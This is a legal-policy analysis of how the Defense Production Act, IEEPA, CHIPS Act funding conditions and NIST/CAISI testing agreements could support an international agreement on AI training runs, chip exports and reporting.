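If the leading AI developers agreed among themselves to stop increasing the size of their training runs for a year, they would risk an antitrust case, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are normally breaking the law. Section 708 could remove most of that risk. It lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that help provide for national defense, and it gives those who carry them out a defense against civil and criminal antitrust suits.

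An AI agreement would go through roughly these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs.
2. An official invites the companies to negotiate, under rules that let the antitrust authorities follow the discussions.
3. The attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
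4. The government approves the text. It expires after five years unless officials renew it.

If a company were later sued, it would have to show that it had acted within the approved agreement, so a side deal on prices would not be protected.

According to LawAI, such an agreement could include shared safety standards, joint research, exchanges of information about dangerous capabilities, and a pause or agreed pace for larger training runs. Standards and information exchanges would be much easier to approve because they restrict competition less. They would also help the United States keep a promise to share information about incidents and test results, since developers could report their findings to one another and the government.

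A pause would be the hardest to justify as national defense. Supporters could argue that a model able to attack power grids or help make a biological weapon is a threat the country needs time to prepare for. Opponents would answer that slowing American companies weakens the armed forces that buy from them. That objection would be much weaker if China had agreed to the same limit, so section 708 may suit an international pause better than a purely American one.

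FEMA used section 708 during the pandemic for an agreement among makers and distributors of medical supplies. On June 11, 2026, Trump made the required finding for munitions (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said that suppliers could then "essentially collude" to solve supply chain problems (Roque (2026), *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). The planned agreements are meant to increase production. An agreement to produce less, or more slowly, would be a new use of the section, though its text refers to national defense and not to output.

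Section 708 depends on consent, so it avoids the legal problems of a cap imposed by order, but any developer could refuse to join and keep training. A president could safely promise another country to seek such an agreement, but should promise a cap only after every major developer had signed. Even then, the companies could leave, and American approval would not protect them from antitrust authorities in Europe.

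### Powers that keep expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The last long extension ran for about six years and ended in 2025. Since then the Act has lapsed once and Congress has extended it three times:

- On September 30, 2025, most of its powers expired.
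- On November 12, 2025, a stopgap spending law revived them until January 30, 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported.
- In December 2025, the annual defense law extended them to September 30, 2026.
- On September 2, 2026, Trump signed another stopgap. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the date to December 11, 2026.

The American Public Power Association, a group of public utilities, says the December date falls a week before Congress is due to adjourn and that lawmakers could pass another stopgap. Past practice suggests they will extend the Act eventually. But an agreement based on the Act needs it to stay in force without a break, and the 2025 lapse lasted six weeks.

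During a lapse, according to Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but companies must keep performing old ones, because the Act preserves any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" entered into before the powers ended. The conditions in a Title III contract would probably survive for the same reason. A regulation under section 705 fits that wording less easily, since companies do not enter into regulations. A developer could therefore plausibly refuse to file a quarterly report that came due during a lapse, and the United States could miss a deadline under its commitment to another country.

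Four provisions of the Act never expire: the ban on using it for wage and price controls without congressional authorization, the protection from liability for companies that obey DPA orders, the government's power to review foreign investments, and section 708. An industry agreement on safety standards under section 708 therefore has a more secure statutory basis than the duty to report training runs, even though companies can leave the agreement.

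### How H.R. 7688 would change the Act

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the temporary powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of August no senator had introduced a matching bill, the Congressional Research Service reports.

H.R. 7688 would narrow Title I. The president can now use the priorities power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense, subject to the findings about scarcity. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined. To repeat the threat against Anthropic, a president would then need a declared emergency. This requirement might not stop a determined president, since presidents declare national emergencies often and easily, but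 it would allow a court to examine the declaration as well.

The bill would mostly help with reporting. It would keep the core of section 705, raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000, and give an agreement that relied on section 705 reports almost five years before the reporting authority expired.

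## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA is permanent, so an agreement that relied on it would not face the lapses that interrupt the DPA. It also covers deals that ECRA probably does not, because IEEPA regulates transactions with foreigners whether or not anything leaves the country. But a president can use it only in a declared emergency, against a threat from abroad. Presidents have mostly used it to impose sanctions. By LawAI's count, it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 national emergencies.

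### From a foreign threat to a legal order

A president who wants to use the act has to take four steps:

1. Identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Its source must lie at least in substantial part outside the United States.
2. Declare a national emergency over that threat under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.
3. Choose from the listed powers. The president can investigate, block, regulate, compel, nullify or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property that a foreigner has an interest in, "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise."
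4. Renew the emergency every year. It ends on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, tells Congress that it will continue and publishes a notice.

Renewal is usually a formality. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) cites a count of 67 emergencies under IEEPA by March 2022, of which 37 were still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

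Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

An order under IEEPA must deal with the threat that the president declared, and a new threat needs a new declaration. To carry out an AI agreement, a president could plausibly declare an emergency over foreign companies' use of American compute to build dangerous models. It would be harder to declare one over a model that an American company trains in the United States. Courts have rarely second-guessed emergency declarations, but the statute's text would support a challenge to this one.

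### Whose transactions the act covers

IEEPA's main powers apply to property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest." The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions programs, interprets "property" to include contracts and services, and "interest" to include indirect interests.

If a company in Shanghai rents chips in a Texas data center, ECRA probably does not cover the rental, because no chip crosses a border. IEEPA can apply whether or not the rental is an export, because the contract gives a foreign company an interest. A president who had declared a suitable emergency could therefore restrict the rental without waiting for Congress to amend ECRA.

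If an American company trains a model on its own chips in the same building, a president's lawyers might look for a foreign interest in the company's investors or lenders, since several leading AI developers have raised money abroad. But shareholders ordinarily don't own the company's machines. A foreign lender's claim on the chips would be a better basis for an order, though a court would probably still see the order as domestic regulation and the foreign interest as a pretext.

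### Model weights and the exemption for information

In 1988 Congress exempted information from IEEPA, and in 1994 it widened the exemption. Under the exemption, the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly," the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

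In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the exemption covers the videos that users share, and the restrictions would probably have regulated those videos indirectly. Congress passed a separate law on TikTok in 2024.

LawAI considers it uncertain whether the exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad. The best argument that it does is that the text covers every format and its list of examples is not exhaustive. But nearly all the examples are things people read, watch or listen to, and people can't read a file of weights. Treasury's sanctions rules also exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption. If weights count as software, that would exclude a commercial model's secret weights, but probably not weights a developer has already published. Treasury's reading seems sensible,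 though a court could reject it.

IEEPA excludes some exports that the government controlled under two sections of the older export statute. Congress repealed those sections in 2018 when it passed ECRA, so it is unclear how much the exclusion still covers.

A model's answers look more like information than its weights do, but Treasury's rules protect only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a model writes each answer on request. On that reading, an AI company could not sell a customer in Iran a service that writes manuals, although a publisher could sell that customer an existing manual. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the statute's exemption for news wire feeds, which agencies sell before anyone has written the stories.

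LawAI suggests that a president could use IEEPA to require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, and to require foreign companies to meet safety conditions before they sell models in the United States. Selling a subscription abroad is plainly a transaction with a foreigner, so a rule on these sales would avoid the dispute over exports that surrounded the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But it would have to survive a legal challenge like TikTok's.

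### The hostage settlement with Iran

In November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter used IEEPA to freeze the Iranian government's property in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran sued and obtained attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property so that it can be used to pay a later judgment. One of these companies, the engineering firm Dames & Moore, claimed about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant.

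The January 1981 agreement that freed the hostages required the United States to undo all this. When Dames & Moore sued, the Supreme Court looked for authority for each step separately:

- **Canceling the attachments** rested on IEEPA, which lets the president "nullify" and "void" rights in foreign property. The companies had obtained their attachments under a license that the government could revoke.
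- **Transferring the frozen assets** also rested on IEEPA, which lets the president "compel" a "transfer."
- **Suspending the lawsuits** did not rest on IEEPA. The Court reasoned that a suit to establish what Iran owed was not itself a transaction in Iranian property. It relied instead on the long practice of claims settlements, which Congress had passed laws to help carry out. It also mattered that the companies could take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague.

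The first two steps are the useful precedent for an AI agreement, which has no such history. The Court accepted that a president may freeze foreign property partly to have something to bargain with. A president could likewise cut off a foreign laboratory's access to American cloud services, then restore it in return for a promise to admit inspectors.

### Export controls without an export statute

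ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, was a temporary law that Congress often failed to renew. Apart from a revival of about nine months, it was out of force from August 1994 until 2018. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush kept the EAR in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. In 2001, Bush identified the threat as, in part, foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology now that the statute had expired. He and his successors renewed that emergency every year.

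The United States helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, during this gap. Each member controls the goods on the agreed lists under its own laws. In January 1998 the Commerce Department revised its control list to match those lists. It also required exporters to report certain shipments, so that the United States could give other members the information it had agreed to exchange.

Thus, for most of two decades, IEEPA supported both export controls and a reporting duty under a nonbinding international arrangement. This is a strong precedent for a promise about chip exports. But Congress had authorized such controls since the 1940s and clearly wanted them to continue, even though it had trouble passing a bill. A president who used IEEPA for a new kind of restriction on AI could not point to similar support from Congress.

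### The tariff ruling of February 2026

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. In February he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he declared an emergency over trade deficits and put tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

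Two small businesses sued in Washington over tariffs imposed under IEEPA, and five others and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade in New York. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. It affirmed the New York plaintiffs' victory and ordered the dismissal of the Washington case, which gave the ruling its name, because only the trade court could hear it.

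Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Writing for six justices, Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons why those words do not cover tariffs:

- The statute lists nine things a president may do and does not mention tariffs or duties.
- The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the trading of securities, for example, but cannot tax it.
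- IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. On the government's reading, part of the act would be unconstitutional.
- Tariffs raise revenue, and none of the other listed powers does.

The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, the rule that courts want clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast importance. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it, and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes or for tariffs that affect foreign affairs. They cited the government's claims that the tariffs would cut deficits by $4 trillion and that agreements made in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is therefore not binding precedent,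 as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and the government defended it under an earlier statute with the same wording. An appeals court upheld that tariff two years before Congress passed IEEPA. Kavanaugh also wrote that courts should not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, and found it odd that a president could block all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of power from a ban, even if it is milder.

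### What the ruling left in place

The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA does authorize. The act's text includes licensing, and nothing in the decision casts doubt on asset freezes. These are the powers an AI agreement would be most likely to need.

The legal authority for embargoes is a little less certain than Kavanaugh's dissent suggests. He wrote that the majority accepted both embargoes and quotas, but the majority expressly declined to set the limits of the power to regulate imports. Somin (2026) argues in *The President Doesn’t Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans* that most of the legal restrictions on tariffs also apply to import bans. A ban on everything from a country that refused to join an AI agreement would be much easier to challenge than a ban on one foreign company's AI products, which would be close to what presidents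 have done for decades.

Under the ruling, a president also cannot use IEEPA to charge money. A president who wanted a share of Nvidia's sales to China, as Trump did with the H200, could not collect it as a tariff under the act.

Roberts described the listed powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." An American company fits neither category when it trains a model in the United States for its own use. A company challenging a domestic cap would quote this sentence, though it does not decide any AI case.

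The decision showed foreign governments the risk of relying on promises that rest on a contested reading of a statute. As part of the truce with Xi in late 2025, Trump had cut the drug tariff on Chinese goods from 20 percent to 10 percent. Less than four months after the two men met, the Court held that he had never had the power to impose the tariff. China lost nothing, but the United States could no longer threaten to raise the tariff again under the same act. Kavanaugh warned of uncertainty over trade deals with China, Britain and Japan. Trump replaced some of the leverage with tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent for up to 150 days.

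### Keeping foreign technology out

Presidents have used IEEPA in three ways that bear on AI. First, in May 2019, Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. His order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that carry an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security. Commerce's rules name China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela as adversaries. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

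Massey thinks the rules could cover some AI models. If so, a president could promise other governments to keep a model off the American market when its developer came from one of the listed countries and had broken an agreed limit. But the TikTok ban relied on the same emergency, so a chatbot developer could raise the same defense.

### The rule for cloud customers that never arrived

The second use is the closest the government has come to monitoring compute under IEEPA. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, at first to freeze the attackers' property. On his last full day in office, in January 2021, Trump used that emergency to order rules requiring American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers were. Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report when a foreigner used an American cloud to train a large model that could help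 with cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders on January 29, 2024. It had three main parts:

- Each provider would run a customer identification program, with minimum standards for the documents and procedures it used to check a foreign customer's identity. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to do the same.
- Providers would report foreign transactions that could result in the training of a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber use.
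- Commerce could impose "special measures" to restrict malicious actors' access to American cloud services, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its announcement.

The rule is still a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not yet enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and Commerce appears to have published neither a final version nor a withdrawal. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the basis for the AI reports but left in place his own 2021 order, which still calls for identity checks. In June 2025 he amended the order that first declared the cyber emergency but did not end the emergency, according to Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025). A president could therefore probably revive the identity checks quickly under the existing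 order, and the AI reports by issuing a new one.

If anything, BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers makes the identification proposal more useful, because the rule depends on what exporters know about a data center's customers, and exporters would learn this through identity checks.

The proposal's weak point is that it relies on an emergency declared over cyberattacks. That emergency would be a poor basis for demanding a report on a foreign customer's training run if the resulting model could help design a pathogen but not help with hacking. An agreement covering dangerous AI in general would therefore need a new emergency declaration.

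### Investment in Chinese AI

The third use is a control on American money. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over certain countries' development of sensitive technologies and ordered the Treasury Department to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The rules took effect on January 2, 2025. Investors may not put money into a Chinese company that develops an AI system if either of these is true:

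- The system is for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use only.
- Its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences.

Investors must notify Treasury about some less powerful systems, including any trained with more than 10^23 operations. Congress has since put controls on outbound investment in a separate statute.

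An agreement could build on these thresholds. The executive branch used IEEPA to tie legal restrictions to the amount of computation in a training run, and Americans who violate them face penalties. But the rule restricts investors, not developers, so a Chinese company can still train a model of any size without American money.

### The six obligations under IEEPA

IEEPA also lets the president require records and reports about any transaction it covers. With that power added, it could support part of every obligation:

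| Obligation | What IEEPA could support | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Control chip exports | A full licensing system, as in 1994–2018 | Little, though ECRA is a firmer basis |
| Count and locate chips | Reports on chips that foreigners own or rent, including in American data centers | A count of chips that Americans own and use themselves |
| Report large training runs | Reports from cloud providers on foreign customers' runs | Reports on American companies' own runs |
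| Cap training | A limit on what foreign customers may train on American clouds | A limit on American companies at home |
| Admit inspectors | Access as a condition of a license for a foreign customer or owner | Entry to a purely American data center |
| Share incidents and test results | Collection of information about foreign users' misuse of models | A general duty on developers to report, or a clear right to pass on company secrets |

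The act is most useful against those who stay outside an agreement or break it. A president could freeze the American assets of a foreign laboratory that exceeded an agreed cap, and forbid American companies to sell it chips, cloud services or software. None of the other four statutes allows such a complete sanction. A willful violation by an American supplier can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

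Even this would not cut the laboratory off completely. Huawei is on BIS's Entity List, but Massey points out that it could still download open-source AI software from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, because a free download involves no transaction for the government to block.

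## Conditions attached to CHIPS Act money

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. Each company that accepts an award signs a contract with conditions, as recipients of DPA Title III money do, whereas ECRA, the DPA and IEEPA mostly let the government give orders. The conditions bind only companies that take the money. By January 2025, Commerce had signed contracts with 19 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK hynix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Those five make nearly all the advanced AI chips produced outside China and the memory used with them.

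### What a company promises

The main conditions, in 15 U.S.C. § 4652 (*Semiconductor incentives*), restrict dealings with "countries of concern," which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department can add others.

For ten years after the award, the company may not make a significant deal that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in one of those countries. NIST's regulations, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), define a material expansion as adding floor space or production lines that increase a plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. If the contract lists a Chinese plant's capacity as 100,000 wafers a year, the company can add space for up to 5,000 more. The limit also applies to corporate affiliates, generally those with at least 80 percent common ownership.

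Both exceptions are for older "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometer generation or earlier. The first lets a company expand an existing plant that makes them, but the plant loses this exception if added space or production lines raise its capacity by 10 percent or more in total and the contract does not provide for that growth. The second lets a company build new capacity for legacy chips if at least 85 percent of the output, by value, goes into final products used in the country of concern. Neither exception would let a company expand production of advanced AI chips in China, because the regulations exclude the newer transistor designs those chips use.

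The second condition bars the company, while the award lasts, from knowingly doing joint research or making technology licensing deals with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national security concerns. Every company organized in China is a foreign entity of concern. The technology includes electronics that BIS controls for national security or regional stability reasons.

This condition could obstruct an agreement with China. If the two governments wanted American and Chinese companies to work together on a chip that can prove its location, an American company with CHIPS money might have to repay its whole award for joining the project. It could still help write a technical standard for such chips, because the regulations exempt standards work. Commerce could also narrow the list of sensitive technologies, because the statute leaves that list to the secretary.

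### How Commerce recovers the money

For an expansion abroad, the process has five steps:

1. The company notifies Commerce of the planned deal, even if it thinks an exception applies. Commerce can also open a review itself.
2. Commerce makes an initial decision within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the company.
3. The company has 14 days to ask Commerce to reconsider, and Commerce then has 60 days to answer.
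4. If the final decision goes against the company, it has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned the deal.
5. If it doesn't, Commerce recovers all the money it has provided, as a debt to the government.

Commerce can accept a "mitigation agreement," in which the company takes steps to reduce the security risk, instead of recovering the full award. But if the company itself breaks the condition on joint research and licensing, the statute requires full recovery.

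NIST expected these limits to cost little to monitor. A new chip plant takes years to build and needs expensive machines, so an expansion would be hard to hide. A condition on where finished chips go would be much harder to check.

### The tax credit

A company that builds a chip plant can also claim a tax credit without negotiating a contract. Congress set the credit at 25 percent of qualifying investment and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. Only projects that begin construction before the end of 2026 qualify.

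The CHIPS Act tax credit has its own limit on expansion in countries of concern, which lasts ten years from when the plant goes into service. If a company breaks it, its tax bill for that year rises by the full amount of the credits it must give up from earlier years, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*. Micron won its award in December 2024, so the award would restrict it until 2034. It expects to open its first New York plant in 2030, so a credit for that plant would restrict it until about 2040.

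The Internal Revenue Service decides which transactions are significant, in coordination with the commerce and defense secretaries. But it does not negotiate terms with each company, so adding an obligation concerning AI chips to the tax credit would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

### Adding duties on AI chips

Commerce has more freedom with awards. Section 4659 of the U.S. Code lets it make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate," and it has already cited that power to go beyond the statute's own conditions. Congress applied the condition on joint research only to the company that receives the award. Commenters argued that Commerce could not extend it to affiliates, so Commerce used its power to set terms to create a separate condition for related companies. LawAI lists federal funding conditions among the more promising existing tools for overseeing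 advanced AI.

Production reports would be the easiest duty to add. Applicants must already tell Commerce what they will make and which customers, or kinds of customers, they plan to sell to, and must provide records on request. A quarterly count of AI chips by customer would be a similar requirement, and chips are easier to count at a few factories than in thousands of data centers. Commerce could also ask TSMC for production figures from Taiwan. The statute bars recipients from spending the money on plants abroad, but it does not bar reports on overseas production, and the limit on expansion already governs what recipients do overseas.

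Commerce could also ask for some help with tracking chips. Companies that make or package chips must have policies against cloning, counterfeiting and relabeling. Requiring them to record a serial number for each chip would fit well with those policies and help investigators trace a smuggled chip to its first buyer. Location reporting is harder to require this way because a chip's designer decides what goes into it, and Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, is not among the 19 companies.

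The statute forbids Commerce to make companies' information public, but exempts information that a company "has consented to be disclosed to third parties." Commerce could write that consent into the contract and name the foreign governments that would receive the counts. This is a clearer route than ECRA or the DPA provides, though a chipmaker may also need its customers' permission.

A funding condition has a weaker legal basis the less it relates to making chips. Congress appropriated the money to build, equip and help run chip plants and to train their workers. Requiring a company to report a plant's output serves that purpose reasonably well, because Congress wanted a secure supply of chips. Banning the company from training large models does not serve it, so the company could argue that Commerce was using a construction subsidy to regulate something else.

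Few recipients train such models. To qualify, a company must be able to finance and build a facility for chips, chip materials or chipmaking equipment. Recipients include Corning and Hemlock Semiconductor, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Under the regulations, Commerce also needs the company's agreement to amend an existing contract, though it can put new terms in a new award. It pays recipients as they complete project milestones, so most of its bargaining power comes from money it has not yet paid. It cannot demand repayment from a company for refusing a new duty. If it withheld a payment the company had earned, it would risk a lawsuit for breach of contract.

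### What renegotiation has achieved

In 2025, the Trump administration set out to get better terms from companies that already had awards. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award worth "4% or less" of a project's total value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more. Neither gave up any federal money, and Micron received another $275 million. Samsung, whose award was worth 12.8 percent of its planned investment, has announced no change. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or canceled.

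Intel's contract changed the most. Its November 2024 award was worth up to $7.9 billion, and the original funding agreement that Intel filed included reporting duties, restrictions and a share of future gains for the government. On August 22, 2025, the government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion in return for shares and a warrant (Intel, 2025). The deal gave the government a 9.9 percent stake. About $5.7 billion of the money was the unpaid part of the award, which Intel would receive early. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS-funded program to supply the military with advanced chips.

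Intel and Commerce amended the funding agreement five days later so that Intel no longer had to meet its project milestones. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the government would also drop the recovery and profit-sharing terms on money it had already paid. Some CHIPS Act restrictions stayed in place, according to TipRanks' *Intel Amends Funding Agreement with U.S. Commerce*.

The government released Intel from duties attached to its award and got little control in exchange. It has no seat on Intel's board and generally votes with the directors. It can buy up to another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. A later president who wanted production reports from Intel would have to negotiate for them, and the government would already have paid out the whole award.

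Commerce could also use early payment to add obligations. It gave Intel its money early in return for shares, and it could offer another chipmaker the same in return for production reports or help with tracking.

Commerce may not have had the legal authority to drop everything it reportedly dropped. The statute requires it to set start and completion dates for every project and to recover money progressively if the company misses them. Commerce can waive recovery for a delay only if the causes were beyond the company's control, and it must tell Congress. If no dates remain in Intel's contract, the amendment is hard to reconcile with the requirement to set them. The ten-year limit on expansion is also statutory, so Commerce could not remove it simply by agreement with Intel. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration might later void the arrangements.

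### How much money is left

Congress appropriated $39 billion for these incentives. Fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, was the last for which it provided new money. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's July report allow a rough estimate of what Commerce could still award:

| Use of the money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Appropriated | 39.0 |
| Awarded to 19 companies by January 2025, excluding loans | −30.7 |
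| Later increase for Micron | −0.3 |
| Secure Enclave | −3.2 |
| Preliminary terms with 12 companies that had no final award as of June 2026 | −1.6 |
| Proposed award to USA Rare Earth, in return for shares | −0.3 |
| **Left over** | **about 2.9** |

The true figure is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out administrative costs, the cost of $5.5 billion in loans and any awards since July. It also assumes the Secure Enclave money came from the same $39 billion. Commerce planned to accept proposals from makers of chip materials and equipment until November 1, so it apparently expected to make more awards.

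Commerce has more bargaining power over companies that are still waiting for payment. The 18 companies other than Intel have awards totaling about $23 billion, including any money already paid. Some of their projects run until October 2033. A president who wanted new duties in these contracts would do better to start soon, because Commerce has less money left to offer after each completed milestone.

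### A fund for countries that match American export controls

Congress also created a way to use chip money to secure promises from other governments. Section 4655, the U.S. Code's *Funding for development and adoption of measurably secure semiconductors*, authorizes the Treasury Department to set up a Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund. The State Department could spend the money with partner countries on secure chips and supply chains, but only after two things had happened:

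- Congress had appropriated money for the fund.
- The secretary of state had entered into "an arrangement or agreement" with the partner governments to take part.

Before signing, the secretary must ensure that each partner's policy for licensing exports of chip technology to China is "substantively equivalent" to American policy. The section also encourages the secretary to seek common verification procedures for goods going to countries that a partner considers a security risk. The section gives the president a firmer basis for an agreement on chips than ECRA does, because Congress expected the State Department to conclude one before spending the money.

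It is unclear whether Treasury ever set up the fund. The law allows but does not require it to, though Treasury must explain to Congress every year if it has not. In 2022 Congress instead gave the State Department $500 million over five years for the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which has an overlapping purpose. CSIS's *State Department Needs to Spend Its CHIPS Fund Wisely* compares this with the $53 billion for domestic chip production and research. The State Department's fund is less than 1 percent of that amount. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it planned to use some of the money to help partner countries prevent the diversion and misuse of advanced chips. Such projects could support an agreement on chip exports, but they do not depend on the export control condition in section 4655.

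If Treasury set up the security fund and Congress paid for it, the fund would suit an agreement among allies to keep chips from China. It would be nearly useless for an agreement with China, because a partner must restrict exports to China to qualify. The restrictions required also change with US policy. When BIS eased its rule on the H200 in January 2026, a partner could have eased its own controls to match and still qualified for the money.

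## NIST standards, testing and voluntary commitments

ECRA, the DPA, IEEPA and the CHIPS Act let officials order, refuse or pay for things, while the laws governing NIST mostly let it take measurements and publish the results. An AI agreement would need shared measurements too, because governments cannot compare reports of large training runs until they agree on how to count the calculations in each run.

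### What Congress lets NIST do

NIST's basic statute, 15 U.S.C. § 272, lets the agency develop measurement methods, advise government and industry, and sign research contracts. It also lets NIST cooperate with foreign governments and international organizations on standard practices and voluntary standards. This is a power to cooperate on the scale Hathaway and colleagues used, so an arrangement with a foreign agency on how to test AI models would have about as strong a legal basis as science agreements usually do.

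In January 2021, Congress added a section on AI, § 278h-1, that requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, take part in the bodies that write them, and maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST may also study AI chips, the safety of AI systems, and methods for auditing them. NIST could use this authority to write a standard for chips that can prove their location.

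A 1986 law lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies. It also forbids the laboratories to disclose trade secrets they obtain from a partner under these agreements.

NIST has no power to demand an AI developer's records, inspect its data centers or fine it for ignoring NIST's guidance. In 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress gave the agency the power to subpoena evidence about building failures, but it has no such power for AI. To investigate an AI incident on behalf of several governments, NIST would need the developer's cooperation or another agency's powers.

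### How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

NIST's documents gain legal force when someone with authority over a company refers to them:

- **Contracts.** Many defense contractors must follow a NIST catalog of security measures because their contracts require it. In 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met such requirements.
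- **Purchase rules.** The commerce secretary can make NIST's computer security standards compulsory for federal agencies. A company that wants to sell those agencies encryption products has to build them to the standard.
- **Regulations.** Under the EAR, sending an encrypted file abroad does not count as an export if the sender meets several conditions. One is that the encryption meets a NIST standard or is at least as effective.
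- **Licenses.** BIS already requires a laboratory test before an H200 goes to China. It could require the laboratory to use a NIST method, and do the same for a check on a chip's location.

When another agency uses NIST's work, the legal power belongs to that agency, and NIST supplies only the technical content. A NIST definition of a large training run could clarify a DPA reporting rule, but it could not extend BIS's licensing power to a training run inside the United States.

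### CAISI and its testing agreements

In 2023, the Commerce Department used NIST's general powers to create the AI Safety Institute, NIST's center for testing AI models. The department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026, news outlets were calling it CAISSI, short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Developers sign voluntary agreements that let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

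The May agreements cover evaluations before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do if someone jailbroke it.

CAISI has worked with foreign counterparts from early on. In late 2024, it worked with the British institute to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The network's founding members included Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China.

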